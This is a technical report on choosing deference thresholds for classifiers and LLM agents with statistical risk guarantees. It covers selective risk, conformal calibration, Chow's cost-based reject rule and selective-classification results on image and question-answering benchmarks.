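# Setting deference thresholds with statistical risk guarantees

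## What a deference threshold is and what its guarantee says

A deference threshold is the uncertainty score above which an automated system asks a person, escalates or abstains instead of acting on its own. The system computes this score for each case, and the score should rise with the chance that the system's answer is wrong or its action harmful. If the score is at or below the threshold, the system goes ahead. Engineers have worked on such rules since the 1950s, and the research literature has several names for them, including the reject option, selective prediction and learning to defer.

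The rule matters more when the system is an agent, a program that edits files, sends messages and calls other software, today usually built on a large language model. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) identify early, confident and irreversible mistakes as the main problem with such systems. An agent that asks before every step saves no work, but if it never asks, nobody gets a chance to stop its mistakes, so someone has to choose a threshold in between.

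People can choose a deference threshold by feel, or they can first fix a limit on the error rate (the risk budget, written α) and then use labelled data to find a threshold that keeps the error rate within that limit. A threshold found the second way can carry a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee is narrower than a phrase like "error rate below 1%" suggests, because there is more than one kind of error rate and more than one thing to average it over.

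### Three rates from one table

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an office agent files documents, answers mail and pays invoices. It proposes 1,000 actions, and its owner later checks all of them, including those the agent stopped to ask about.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed (score at or below the threshold) | 594 | 6 | 600 |
| Deferred (score above the threshold) | 346 | 54 | 400 |
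| All proposed actions | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The acting rate is the share of cases the agent handles without help, here 600 of 1,000, or 60%. Much of the literature calls this "coverage", but that word is also used for set coverage, the probability that a set of candidate answers contains the right one. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases the agent acted on, here 6 of 600, or 1%. The acted-and-wrong rate is the share of all cases, deferred ones included, in which the agent acted and was wrong, here 6 of 1,000, or 0.6%. It equals the acting rate times the selective risk.

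Without the threshold, the agent would have made 60 mistakes. The threshold prevented 54 of them, but it also led the agent to ask 346 questions that were answered "yes, go ahead".

A limit of 1% means different things for the two error rates. If the agent had executed only 10 actions out of 1,000 and got 6 of them wrong, its acted-and-wrong rate would be 0.6%, within the limit, but its selective risk would be 60%. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) calls these two rates marginal and selective deployment risk. It recommends the acted-and-wrong rate when total harm must stay under a fixed amount, because a limit of α on each case caps the expected total over m cases at αm. It recommends selective risk when every case the system handles should be low-risk. Its definitions also replace the yes-or-no error with a loss between 0 and 1, so that a slightly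 wrong medical report can count for less than a badly wrong one.

Raising the threshold can only add errors, so the acted-and-wrong rate never falls, but selective risk can rise or fall. If the next 100 executed actions are all correct, for example, selective risk drops from 1% to 6 in 700, about 0.86%. This makes selective risk harder to control. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) scores each correct executed action as −α and each wrong one as 1 − α. Selective risk is at most α exactly when the expected total score is zero or less. In the table, with α at 1%, the 594 correct actions contribute −5.94 and the 6 wrong ones contribute 5.94, so the total is zero and the agent is exactly at its limit.

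Because that balance moves up and down as the threshold rises, choosing the highest threshold that looks acceptable on past data is not safe in general. Wang and colleagues construct an exact counterexample in which an earlier published method of this type exceeds its risk budget. They also show that any excess is larger when the agent seldom acts. If the balance is off by a tenth of a percentage point per case, selective risk exceeds the budget by a tenth of a point when the agent acts on every case, and by two points when it acts on one case in twenty.

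### The calibration set and exchangeability

The owner in the example knew all 1,000 outcomes. In practice nobody does, so the threshold has to come from a calibration set of cases with known right answers that were kept out of the model's training. Each case has a score and a record of whether the system got it right. The standard tutorial, Angelopoulos and Bates's *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), explains that performance on these cases is a fair measure because the model has never seen them. Once the calibration set has determined the threshold, however, counting errors on the same cases is no longer a fair test of that threshold. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, therefore reserves another labelled set, the audit set, that plays no part in choosing the threshold.

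Exchangeability connects the calibration set to future cases. It is the assumption that shuffling the calibration and future cases together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy it. If 99 calibration cases and one new case are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new case is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, so the chance that it has the highest score is exactly 1 in 100. This holds for any model and any score, good or bad, which is why Bai and Jin can prove their guarantees without modelling the data.

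The assumption fails easily. If the office calibrates its agent in spring and switches accounting software in summer, the summer invoices are no longer interchangeable with the spring ones. This is a distribution shift, and the guarantee does not hold under it without further work. The system can also cause the shift itself. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) studies a doctor and an AI system that jointly list possible diagnoses. Over time the doctor may learn which patients the system handles well and change the lists she proposes, so the old calibration cases no longer reflect how the two work together. Something similar seems likely with an agent that asks for permission, since people soon learn which requests it carries out without asking.

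### An average over calibration sets, or a promise about one

Even when exchangeability holds, the threshold depends on which cases happened to be in the calibration set. A marginal guarantee holds on average over all cases and all the calibration sets one might have drawn.

Suppose 100 offices each draw their own calibration set and set their own threshold with an error budget of 1%. If 90 of them end up with a true error rate of 0.5% and the other 10 with 5.5%, the average is 1%. This satisfies a marginal guarantee at 1%, even though ten offices have error rates more than five times their limit.

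A high-probability guarantee adds a second number, δ, and applies to the threshold an office actually deploys. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen threshold meets the budget. With δ at 5%, we expect at most about five of the 100 offices to exceed 1%, so the example above would violate the guarantee. The guarantee doesn't limit how far those offices may exceed 1%, and an office can't tell from it whether it is one of them.

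Conformal prediction methods output a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. The coverage that a given calibration set produces varies, and its distribution is known exactly. It is a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with a 90% target and 1,000 calibration cases, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%. By the same formula, the spread is about three times as wide with 100 cases. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes the marginal guarantee as controlling only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail gives the probability that a calibration set produces low coverage. Zwart uses the distribution to choose the setting. The user specifies α and δ, and the method returns the least conservative setting that keeps the probability of missing the α target below δ.

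A high-probability guarantee usually requires a more cautious threshold or more labelled data. When data are scarce, there may be no threshold that qualifies. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) drops any group of users or questions with fewer than 30 calibration cases, because a very small sample cannot support the guarantee even if it contains no errors.

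Some published work confuses the two guarantees. Salem and colleagues present conformal risk control, a well-known calibration method, as a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, but the standard method bounds an expected loss, which is a marginal guarantee. The confidence bound they compute is of the high-probability type. Anyone who relies on a certified threshold should check whether its guarantee includes a δ before assuming that it covers the one copy they are running.

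### Why the model's own confidence will not do

Calibration takes labelled cases and some care. A shortcut is to ask the model how sure it is and let it act when its estimate is above, say, 70%. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such estimates are. Agents built on three frontier models of the time attempted 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that span several files. A second agent, built on the same model as the first, then reviewed each finished piece of code and estimated the probability that it was correct.

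The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers estimated on average a 73% chance that the work was right, but 35% of it was. The average estimate was 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, where 22% of the work was right, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, where 27% was right. Across all the models and ways of asking, 62% of the estimates on failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, so the shortcut would have accepted most of the failures.

When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the GPT reviewers' estimates against the known outcomes, the average gap between stated and actual success rates fell to about one percentage point. But rescaling doesn't change how the estimates rank the cases, and the ranking was poor. The chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure was 0.58 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.70), where guessing would give 0.5. In the extreme case, which Lin and colleagues describe, a predictor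 gives the overall success rate for every task, so it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in deciding when to ask.

At least one study finds a stronger ranking. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three ways of prompting agents for their confidence and finds that all three give overconfident answers that still help sort likely successes from likely failures. But Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that uses only the step number. The quality of a score seems to depend a good deal on the task and the model, and has to be measured each time.

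### What a good score buys

Although the guarantee holds for any score, a bad score makes the agent ask more often. Without a threshold, the office agent is wrong on 60 actions in 1,000, or 6%. If its score is replaced with random numbers, it can keep the acted-and-wrong rate within a 0.6% budget only by acting on a random tenth of its cases and asking about the rest. With the score in the table, it met the same budget while acting on 60%. The random score does even worse under a 1% budget on selective risk. About 6% of the actions it selects are wrong at any threshold, so the agent can meet the budget only by never acting.

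Calibration sets the error rate, and the score determines how often the agent must ask to reach it. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point about prediction sets, which remain valid but become useless when the score is pure noise.

In practice, some scores let a model answer far more questions than others at the same error rate. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two scores for Qwen-7B, a small open model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. At a 10% error rate, the model could answer 0.9% of the questions when scored by the average likelihood it assigned to its answer, and 46.3% when scored by checking its own answer. These figures were measured on a benchmark with known answers and carry no guarantee. The advantage of self-checking was less clear on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. There, self-checking reduced the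 error rate at an 80% acting rate from 44.4% to 39.5%, but a simpler score based on total likelihood did better, at 37.5%. Researchers usually compare scores by their risk–coverage curves, which plot selective risk against acting rate for every possible threshold.

### Which errors fill the budget

A risk limit also permits errors up to that limit. In the table, the agent's owner limited selective risk to 1%, and the agent reached that limit with six wrong actions. Under a yes-or-no loss, six letters put in the wrong folder count the same as six payments to a fraudster. A graded loss can count worse errors more heavily, but many small successes can still offset one disaster in the average. Even at an acted-and-wrong rate of 0.6%, an agent that handles a million cases takes 6,000 wrong actions.

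There is some reason to expect the remaining errors to be unrepresentative, because each is a case in which the score was low enough to pass the threshold and the agent was wrong anyway. If the score is often too low for one kind of action, the errors will tend to be of that kind. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population. A system that is always right about the larger group and always wrong about the smaller one meets a 90% target exactly. In the office, 20 of the 600 executed actions might be payments to new suppliers. If all six errors are among them, the agent gets 30% of those payments wrong and its selective risk is still 1%.

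Experiments show milder versions of the same problem. Salem and colleagues calibrated one threshold on a mixture of easy and hard questions, then changed the mixture moderately. The threshold exceeded the budget in up to 47% of trials. Using a separate threshold for each group removed the violations for two of the three models on one benchmark, but lowered the share of questions those models answered by 22 to 37 percentage points.

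A threshold can therefore meet its guarantee without determining what matters most, which is the kind of errors that occur within the allowed limit. They may be a representative sample of the system's ordinary mistakes, or they may be concentrated in one rare kind of case and include the catastrophic ones.

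## Chow's character reader: rejecting by cost or by an error limit

In the 1950s, engineers were building machines to read the numbers on cheques and other business documents. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the American office-machine maker Burroughs Corporation, worked out when such a machine should name a character and when it should reject it as too ambiguous (*An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, 1957). Chow derived the threshold from the costs of each error and each rejection, whereas the owner of the office agent started with a tolerable error rate.

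The reader handled numerals and a few symbols printed in magnetic ink. A permanent magnet magnetised each character, and a read head turned it into an electrical signal. A delay line held a row of voltage samples from the signal, which the recognition circuits compared with the ideal signal of each possible character. Smudged printing and electrical noise kept the samples from matching exactly. One simple safeguard was to reject a character if the second-best match exceeded a preset fraction of the best. This safeguard was not optimal for either of the two kinds of noise Chow analysed.

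### From costs to a threshold

Chow assumed that the designer knows how often each character occurs and how likely it is to produce any given signal. Bayes' theorem then gives each character's posterior probability, which is its probability given the signal received. He also assigned a cost to every outcome, lowest for a correct reading, higher for a rejection, and highest for a misreading. Some misreadings can have higher costs than others. He remarks that registering a four as an asterisk may be less serious than registering it as a nine.

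For each signal, the machine computes the expected cost of every possible answer by multiplying the posterior probability of each character by the cost of giving that answer when that character is the true one, then adding up the results. It gives the answer with the lowest expected cost, unless that cost is higher than the cost of rejecting, in which case it rejects. Since the choice for one character doesn't affect the next, minimizing the expected cost of each choice also minimizes the average cost.

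Suppose, with invented numbers, that rejecting a signal costs 1, reading a four as a nine costs 50, and reading a four as an asterisk costs 5. If a signal is 97% likely to be a nine and 3% likely to be a four, answering "nine" has an expected cost of 1.5, so the machine rejects it. If the signal is 97% likely to be an asterisk and 3% likely to be a four, answering "asterisk" has an expected cost of 0.15, so the machine answers, although the chance of error is the same.

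When all errors cost the same, the rule becomes a single threshold. Let r be the probability that the most likely answer is wrong, and let w_c, w_r and w_e be the costs of a correct reading, a rejection and an error. Answering has an expected cost of w_c(1 − r) + w_e r, and rejecting costs w_r. The machine should therefore reject when

r > (w_r − w_c) / (w_e − w_c).

The right-hand side, t, is the deference threshold, and r is the uncertainty score. If correct readings cost nothing, t is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. For example, if a clerk's check costs 20 pence and a misread amount costs £10, t is 2%.

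### What one more rejection buys

Chow returned to the subject in 1970 with a paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints it with the 1957 paper and a 1972 paper by Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell that restates its main equations.

Let R be the share of all characters that the machine rejects and E the share that it misreads, which is the acted-and-wrong rate. Suppose the designer lowers the threshold from 2% to 1.9%. The machine now also rejects the characters whose r lies between those two values. If they make up one character in a thousand, R rises by 0.001. The machine would have misread about 2% of them, so E falls by about 0.00002. Dividing the change in E by the change in R gives about −0.02, which is minus the threshold. As the steps get smaller this becomes exact:

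dE/dR = −t.

At a threshold of 2%, then, it takes 50 extra rejections to avoid one more error, and at 0.1% it takes 1,000. The more a machine already rejects, the fewer errors each further rejection prevents. Someone who picks a point on the error–reject curve for another reason, such as the number of clerks available, has also in effect chosen how much a rejection counts relative to an error, and the slope at that point gives this ratio.

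Adding up these small changes gives E(t) = −∫ y dR(y), with y running from 0 to t. The error rate is therefore determined by how the reject rate changes with the threshold. Counting rejections doesn't require the right answers, so a designer can estimate the error rate from unlabelled characters. Fukunaga and Kessell showed that averaging r over unlabelled characters gives a steadier estimate of the error rate than counting mistakes on the same number of labelled ones. All of this assumes that the posterior probabilities are correct.

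The machine can avoid errors altogether if the noise is limited enough that some signals could only have come from one character. It accepts those signals and rejects every signal that two or more characters could have produced. Chow called this an error-free system, and its drawback is the share of characters it rejects. With unlimited noise, such as the bell-curve noise in one of his examples, any character could produce any signal, so the machine would have to reject everything to avoid errors.

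### Limits in place of a price

The cost rule requires expressing errors and rejections in the same unit, which is hard when, for example, an error harms a patient and a rejection takes ten minutes of a doctor's time. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) compares the cost rule with two alternatives that don't require a common unit. One maximizes the acting rate within a fixed limit on selective risk. The other minimizes selective risk while keeping the acting rate at or above a fixed minimum, which limits rejections.

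They prove that all three problems have the same form of solution. The system picks the answer with the lowest expected cost, gives it if its risk is below a cut-off, and rejects if the risk is above. For cases exactly at the cut-off, it may have to give the answer with some fixed probability. Chow had already found part of this in 1957. He showed that the machine with the lowest misreading rate at a fixed reject rate is the cost-based machine, with its constant chosen to produce that reject rate.

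The solution has to be a cut-off on risk. Suppose a system acts on a case with a 5% chance of error and asks about another with a 3% chance. If it swaps the two, its acting rate stays the same and its selective risk falls. Under an error limit, the swap leaves room to act on something else. The best system therefore contains no such pair, and it acts on cases in order of risk, starting with the safest.

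The optimal rule randomises when many cases share the same risk and only some of them fit under the limit. Suppose 500 cases have a 1% chance of error, 500 have a 6% chance, and the limit on selective risk is 2%. Acting on all 1,000 gives 35 expected errors, or 3.5%, which is over the limit. Acting on only the 1% cases gives 5 expected errors, where the limit allows 10. Each 6% case adds 0.06 expected errors and raises the allowance by 0.02, so it uses 0.04 of the 5 spare errors, and 125 such cases fit. The rule therefore acts on each 6% case with probability one quarter, which gives 12.5 expected errors in an expected 625 cases, or exactly 2%.

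It would be odd for an office to choose at random which of its equally doubtful cheques a clerk looks at. With a plain threshold, the system acts on the 1% cases and asks about all the others. Random choice is unnecessary if the risks vary smoothly from case to case, because hardly any cases fall exactly on the cut-off. The cost rule doesn't need it either, because acting and asking cost the same at the cut-off.

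### How easy cases loosen an error limit

The three rules have the same form, but their cut-offs depend on different things. The cost rule's cut-off depends only on the cost. The cut-offs of the other two depend on a limit that doesn't involve cost and on the mixture of cases, so they change when the mixture does.

Suppose 4,000 easy cases, each with a 0.1% chance of error, join the 1,000 above. If the system acts on all 5,000, it expects 4 errors from the new cases, 5 from the 1% cases and 30 from the 6% cases. That makes 39 errors in 5,000 cases, or 0.78%, which is under the 2% limit. The rule with the error limit now acts on every 6% case, though their chance of error is the same. If the cost of asking is 2% of the cost of an error, the cost rule still sends those cases to a person.

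The table gives the number of 6% cases each rule asks about and the expected total number of errors. One rule may ask about at most 10% of cases.

| Rule | Original 1,000 cases | With 4,000 easy cases added |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk at most 2%, plain threshold | asks about 500; 5 errors | asks about 0; 39 errors |
| Questions on at most 10% of cases | asks about 100; 29 errors | asks about 500; 9 errors |
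| Asking costs 2% of an error | asks about 500; 5 errors | asks about 500; 9 errors |

Adding easy cases makes the system more cautious under a limit on questions, because 10% of a larger workload allows more questions. Under an error limit, adding easy cases lets the system act on riskier ones. In the larger mixture, the system could have acted on all of the 500 hardest cases within its 2% limit even if each had an 18% chance of error.

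In Franc and colleagues' proof, the cut-off for a single case equals the error limit plus a quantity that is never negative. A 2% limit therefore never stops the system from acting on a case whose own risk is below 2%, and it lets the system act on riskier cases whenever there are safer ones to average them with. The same happens with a limit on the acted-and-wrong rate.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the limit is for. A bank that cares only about its total losses per cheque may accept a 0.78% error rate, which saves it 500 questions. But the cost rule counts those 500 questions as equal to 10 errors, and asking them would have prevented 30. The people whose cases fall in the 6% group also don't benefit from everyone else's being easy. In practice, if an office agent's log counts every opened file as an action, a long run of trivial steps lets the agent make more doubtful payments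 under the same limit.

Rejecting by cost can also account for how serious each error is, as Chow's weights did. If asking a question has a weight of 1, misfiling a letter 10 and paying a fraudster 10,000, the agent should ask before filing when its chance of error is above 10% and before paying when it is above 0.01%. An error limit can make this distinction only with a graded loss or a separate limit for each kind of action.

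### Estimated probabilities

Chow assumed the posterior probabilities were known, but in practice a designer has to estimate them. For example, Griffin, King and Tunis built an experimental reader for banks' magnetic-ink characters and obtained its decision function through a training procedure (*A pattern identification system using linear decision functions*).

In simulations, Fukunaga and Kessell drew examples from two bell-shaped distributions, modelled on measurements of the letters A and B, and estimated the parameters from samples of various sizes. The error rate they calculated from the reject rate was far below the system's actual error rate. For a simpler version of the problem, they found that a designer needs at least ten training examples per class for every measured feature to come reasonably close to the optimal curve. Estimating errors without labels therefore fails in the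 usual case, where the model behind the probabilities is uncertain.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated posteriors are inaccurate, and proposes a separate reject threshold for each class. For example, if a model is overconfident about nines and underconfident about fours, a single threshold on its stated probabilities corresponds to a higher actual risk of error for nines than for fours.

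Another response is to avoid estimating the probabilities at all. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) observe that Chow's rule uses very little of the information in a posterior. If a rejection costs 0.2 times as much as an error, the system should answer when the top class has a probability above 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Estimating the exact probability is hard, particularly with very flexible models such as deep neural networks.

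They therefore train classifiers to decide only whether a class's probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose a false positive costs a and a missed positive costs 1 − a. If the probability of a positive is p, answering "positive" has an expected cost of a(1 − p) and answering "negative" has an expected cost of (1 − a)p, so "positive" has the lower expected cost exactly when p is above a. A classifier trained with a set to 0.8 thus learns directly where p exceeds 0.8. With several classes, the designer trains one such classifier for each class against all the rest. If exactly one of them answers "positive", the system gives that class, and if none does, it rejects. Two positive answers can't both be right, because two classes can't both have a probability above 0.8.

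The method allows a wider choice of training objectives, including some that handle mislabelled data better but cannot produce probabilities. However, the rejection cost is built into the training, so changing it requires retraining. A designer who uses estimated probabilities only has to move the threshold.

### Unequal and unknown costs

With two classes and unequal costs, the rule has two thresholds. Suppose a missed positive costs 1,000, a false alarm 10 and a question 1. Labelling a case negative has a lower expected cost than asking when the probability of a positive is below 0.1%, and labelling it positive does when that probability is above 90%. The system asks about every case in between, which is a wide and asymmetric band.

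Francesco Tortorella found such thresholds without using posteriors. His method uses the ROC curve, which plots the share of positives a classifier catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags at every score threshold. The designer picks the two points on the curve that minimise the total cost, and the system rejects cases whose scores fall between the two corresponding thresholds. The score only has to rank the cases correctly. *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (2005) connected this approach with a generalised version of Chow's rule. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, describe the two as equivalent in theory and cite comparisons on real data in which the ROC version did better, as one would expect if the estimated posteriors were poor.

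ROC methods still need the costs. Tadeusz Pietraszek's version limits the overall reject rate and minimises a cost-weighted error within that limit, so it needs only the ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error. Guan and colleagues replace the costs with two limits, one on the share of positives the system may reject and one on the share of negatives. Their algorithm, BA2, starts with a rejection band that spans the whole ROC curve and moves the ends inwards in small steps until both limits hold.

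The researchers compared BA2 with Pietraszek's method on four public datasets. The difference was largest on abalone, a shellfish dataset with 335 positives among 4,177 examples. With equal error costs and a 30% limit on overall rejections, Pietraszek's method rejected 73% of the positives and 27% of the negatives, and correctly classified 26% of the remaining positives. With a 30% limit on rejections in each class, BA2 rejected 28% of the positives and 29% of the negatives, and correctly classified 83% of the remaining positives. When the researchers set the cost of a missed positive to twice that of a false alarm, Pietraszek's method rejected 42% of the positives and correctly classified 73% of the rest.

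Much of the gap therefore came from assuming equal costs, which was probably wrong for these data. BA2 still requires users to judge costs. A user who allows 10% rejections for positives and 30% for negatives is judging which mistakes matter, in a form that is harder to compare with money or harm. BA2 also limits the number of rejections but not the number of errors.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, extend the cost rule to predictions of a quantity, such as a price or a dose, and let each case have its own cost of rejection. If the loss is the squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome for cases of that kind, and its expected loss is the variance. The system should therefore reject a case when the variance is larger than the cost of rejecting it. The variance is as hard to know as a posterior, so they train a predictor and a rejector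 together. They note that training can go wrong if the predictor starts out with very large errors, because rejecting everything then gives the lowest loss and the rejector learns to do that.

When the probabilities are unreliable, an error limit is easier to check than a rejection cost. Anyone with labelled cases can check the limit by counting errors among the cases the system acted on, with a statistical margin for sample size. Checking a threshold set by cost requires the error rate among cases right at the threshold, and there may be few of those.

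## An image classifier with a guaranteed error rate: selective risk and the risk–coverage curve

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents an algorithm that sets a confidence threshold by counting errors among accepted cases. The user supplies a trained classifier, a limit on selective risk and a small probability δ. The algorithm returns a threshold meant to keep selective risk within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. Geifman and El-Yaniv used a risk limit instead of Chow's costs because, in cases like an autopilot, it is hard to assign a cost to handing control back to the driver.

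An image classifier's last layer gives each category a positive number, and the numbers add up to 1. The confidence score is the largest of these numbers. It doesn't have to be a true probability, because the algorithm uses it only to rank the images.

### The error rate behind two errors in 500

Suppose a threshold accepts 500 calibration cases and the classifier gets 2 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 0.4%, but the true rate could easily be higher. A classifier with a true error rate of 1% would make two or fewer errors in 500 cases about 12% of the time.

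The exact binomial limit, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson limit, is the true error rate b at which a result this good would happen only 5% of the time:

Σ C(500, j) b^j (1 − b)^(500 − j) = 0.05, summing over j = 0, 1, 2.

The solution is b = 1.25%, so the 95% upper limit is about three times the observed rate. Even with no errors in 500 cases, the limit would be 0.6%. The calculation assumes the cases are independent draws from one source and makes no assumptions about the classifier.

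### Searching for the threshold

The algorithm sorts the calibration cases by confidence and looks for the loosest threshold whose upper limit on the error rate is below the target. With 1,000 cases, it first tests the threshold that accepts the most confident 500. If the upper limit is low enough, it tries about 750, and otherwise about 250. It keeps halving the remaining range, for ten steps in total.

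At each step, a bad threshold can look good because it happens to produce few errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore divide δ equally among the steps. If each of ten limits fails with probability at most 0.5%, the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%. For 2 errors in 500 cases, using 0.5% instead of 5% for each limit raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1.25% to 1.84%.

This argument has a gap. The proof assumes that the designer picked each threshold in advance, but the search uses error counts on the same cases to choose which threshold to try next. A stricter version would divide δ among all the thresholds the search could have reached. With 1,000 of them, the limit for 2 errors in 500 is 2.9%. The robot arm example later in this report uses another method for testing many thresholds.

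### The results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on three standard image collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 1,000 categories. They used two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and set δ to 0.1%. They calibrated on half of each validation set and tested on the other half, which was about 5,000 images for each CIFAR collection and 25,000 for ImageNet. In the "top-five" task, an answer counts as right if the correct category is among the network's five best guesses.

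| Images and network | Limit on selective risk | Acting rate | Error rate on accepted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 5% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet top-five, ResNet-50 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.9% |
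| ImageNet top-five, ResNet-50 | 5% | 88.5% | 4.6% |

Without a threshold, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 6.5% of images. With one, it could classify 79% of images at a 1% error rate and defer the rest. The harder datasets required deferring a far larger share of images to meet the same limit.

Every test error rate was within its target, but the paper's upper bounds are lower than its own formula gives. For CIFAR-10 with a 1% target, the rounded figures imply that the network accepted about 3,911 calibration images and got 31 wrong. With δ at 0.1%, the binomial bound for those counts is about 1.3%, or 1.5% after dividing δ across the 13 search steps, but the paper lists 0.99%. The abstract describes the top-five result at 2% as guaranteed with probability 99.9%, but the formula gives a bound of about 2.3%. The measured test errors are unaffected, but a search that kept δ at 0.1%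 would have accepted fewer images.

The 2017 algorithm adds a threshold to an existing classifier. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) addressed a question they had left open by training the classifier and its reject option together. They found a consistently better trade-off between errors and acting rate on several datasets.

### Reading a risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve has the acting rate on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical axis. At the right-hand end the system acts on every case, so the height there is its ordinary error rate. Moving left means deferring more, starting with the least confident cases. A user with an error limit draws a horizontal line at that limit and takes the rightmost point where the curve is on or below the line. A user with a fixed number of reviewers draws a vertical line instead and reads off the error rate.

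Geifman and El-Yaniv used such curves to compare their simple score with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answer varies. On the CIFAR images, the curves were nearly identical. On ImageNet, when the classifier acted on 60% of images, the error rate was 10% with their score and more than 20% with dropout.

The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all acting rates, so a smaller area is better. The area is convenient for ranking scores, but it weights all acting rates equally, including those a user would never choose. The two models in this table are invented, and each is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases.

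| Acting rate | Selective risk, model A | Selective risk, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 40% | 2% | 3% |
| 60% | 4% | 3% |
| 80% | 7% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The two models have the same average error rate across these five points. With a 2% error limit, model A can act on 40% of cases, while model B exceeds the limit at every share shown. With a 3% limit, model B can act on 60% of cases and model A cannot. If an office has enough staff to check 40% of cases and leaves the other 60% to the model, model A makes 24 errors per 1,000 cases and model B makes 18.

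Model B is weak at the left-hand end of the curve, where its 200 most confident answers include six errors, compared with one for Model A. A stricter threshold can't remove confident errors like these without also removing nearly all the other answers. This part of the curve also has the fewest cases, so estimates from a small test set are unreliable there.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) argue that papers on abstention in language models usually report measures like the area under a curve and give no practical guidance on choosing a policy. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) still report such a measure in *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*. They use reinforcement learning to tune two cut-offs that decide whether a model gives one answer, several or none, and report gains of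 up to 21% in the area under an accuracy–rejection curve. Their procedure scores each trial setting on the test set, so the 90% set coverage they measured on those questions is not guaranteed on new ones.

### A stricter threshold can raise the error rate

Unlike the acted-and-wrong rate, selective risk can rise when the system acts less. In the earlier example, the system accepted 500 cases and made 2 errors. If the designer tightens the threshold to accept only 200 of those cases, and the 300 dropped were all correct, the observed error rate rises from 0.4% to 1%. The upper limit rises from 1.25% to 3.1%, partly because the sample is smaller. A user who certifies one threshold and then tightens it to be safe therefore no longer has a certificate.

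The halving search can also miss a good threshold. Suppose the target error rate is 2%, the most confident 500 cases contain 6 errors, and the next 300 contain none. The search tests the 500 first and finds an upper limit of about 3%, so it then tries only smaller groups. It never reaches the threshold that accepts 800 cases, which would have passed with an upper limit just under 2%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that the search may end without any threshold that meets the target. The algorithm returns the upper limit for the threshold it ends on, so a user should check that number before relying on the threshold.

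The standard form of conformal risk control requires a loss that never increases as the threshold tightens, so it also cannot be applied directly when selective risk rises.

### Letting a language model say "I don't know"

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting the acted-and-wrong rate. They asked Gemini Pro, a Google language model, each question once at its most deterministic setting and ten more times with random variation. The model then judged how many of the ten extra answers meant the same as the first, and the system abstained if too few did. They set the agreement threshold with conformal risk control, so their guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

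They compared this agreement score with the likelihood that the model assigned to its own answer on two question sets. Temporal Sequences asks when a person could have done something, and some of the model's answers are long. TriviaQA has short factual answers. The last column below is the second-to-last column divided by the acting rate.

| Questions and limit | Score | Abstains | Acted-and-wrong rate | Selective risk, approximately |
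|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | agreement | 33% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | likelihood | 61% | 3.8% | 10% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | agreement | 65% | 7.1% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | likelihood | 54% | 6.2% | 14% |

All four settings meet their limits. But on TriviaQA with the agreement score, about one in five answers that a user receives is wrong. The 10% limit applies to all questions, including the 65% that the system declined.

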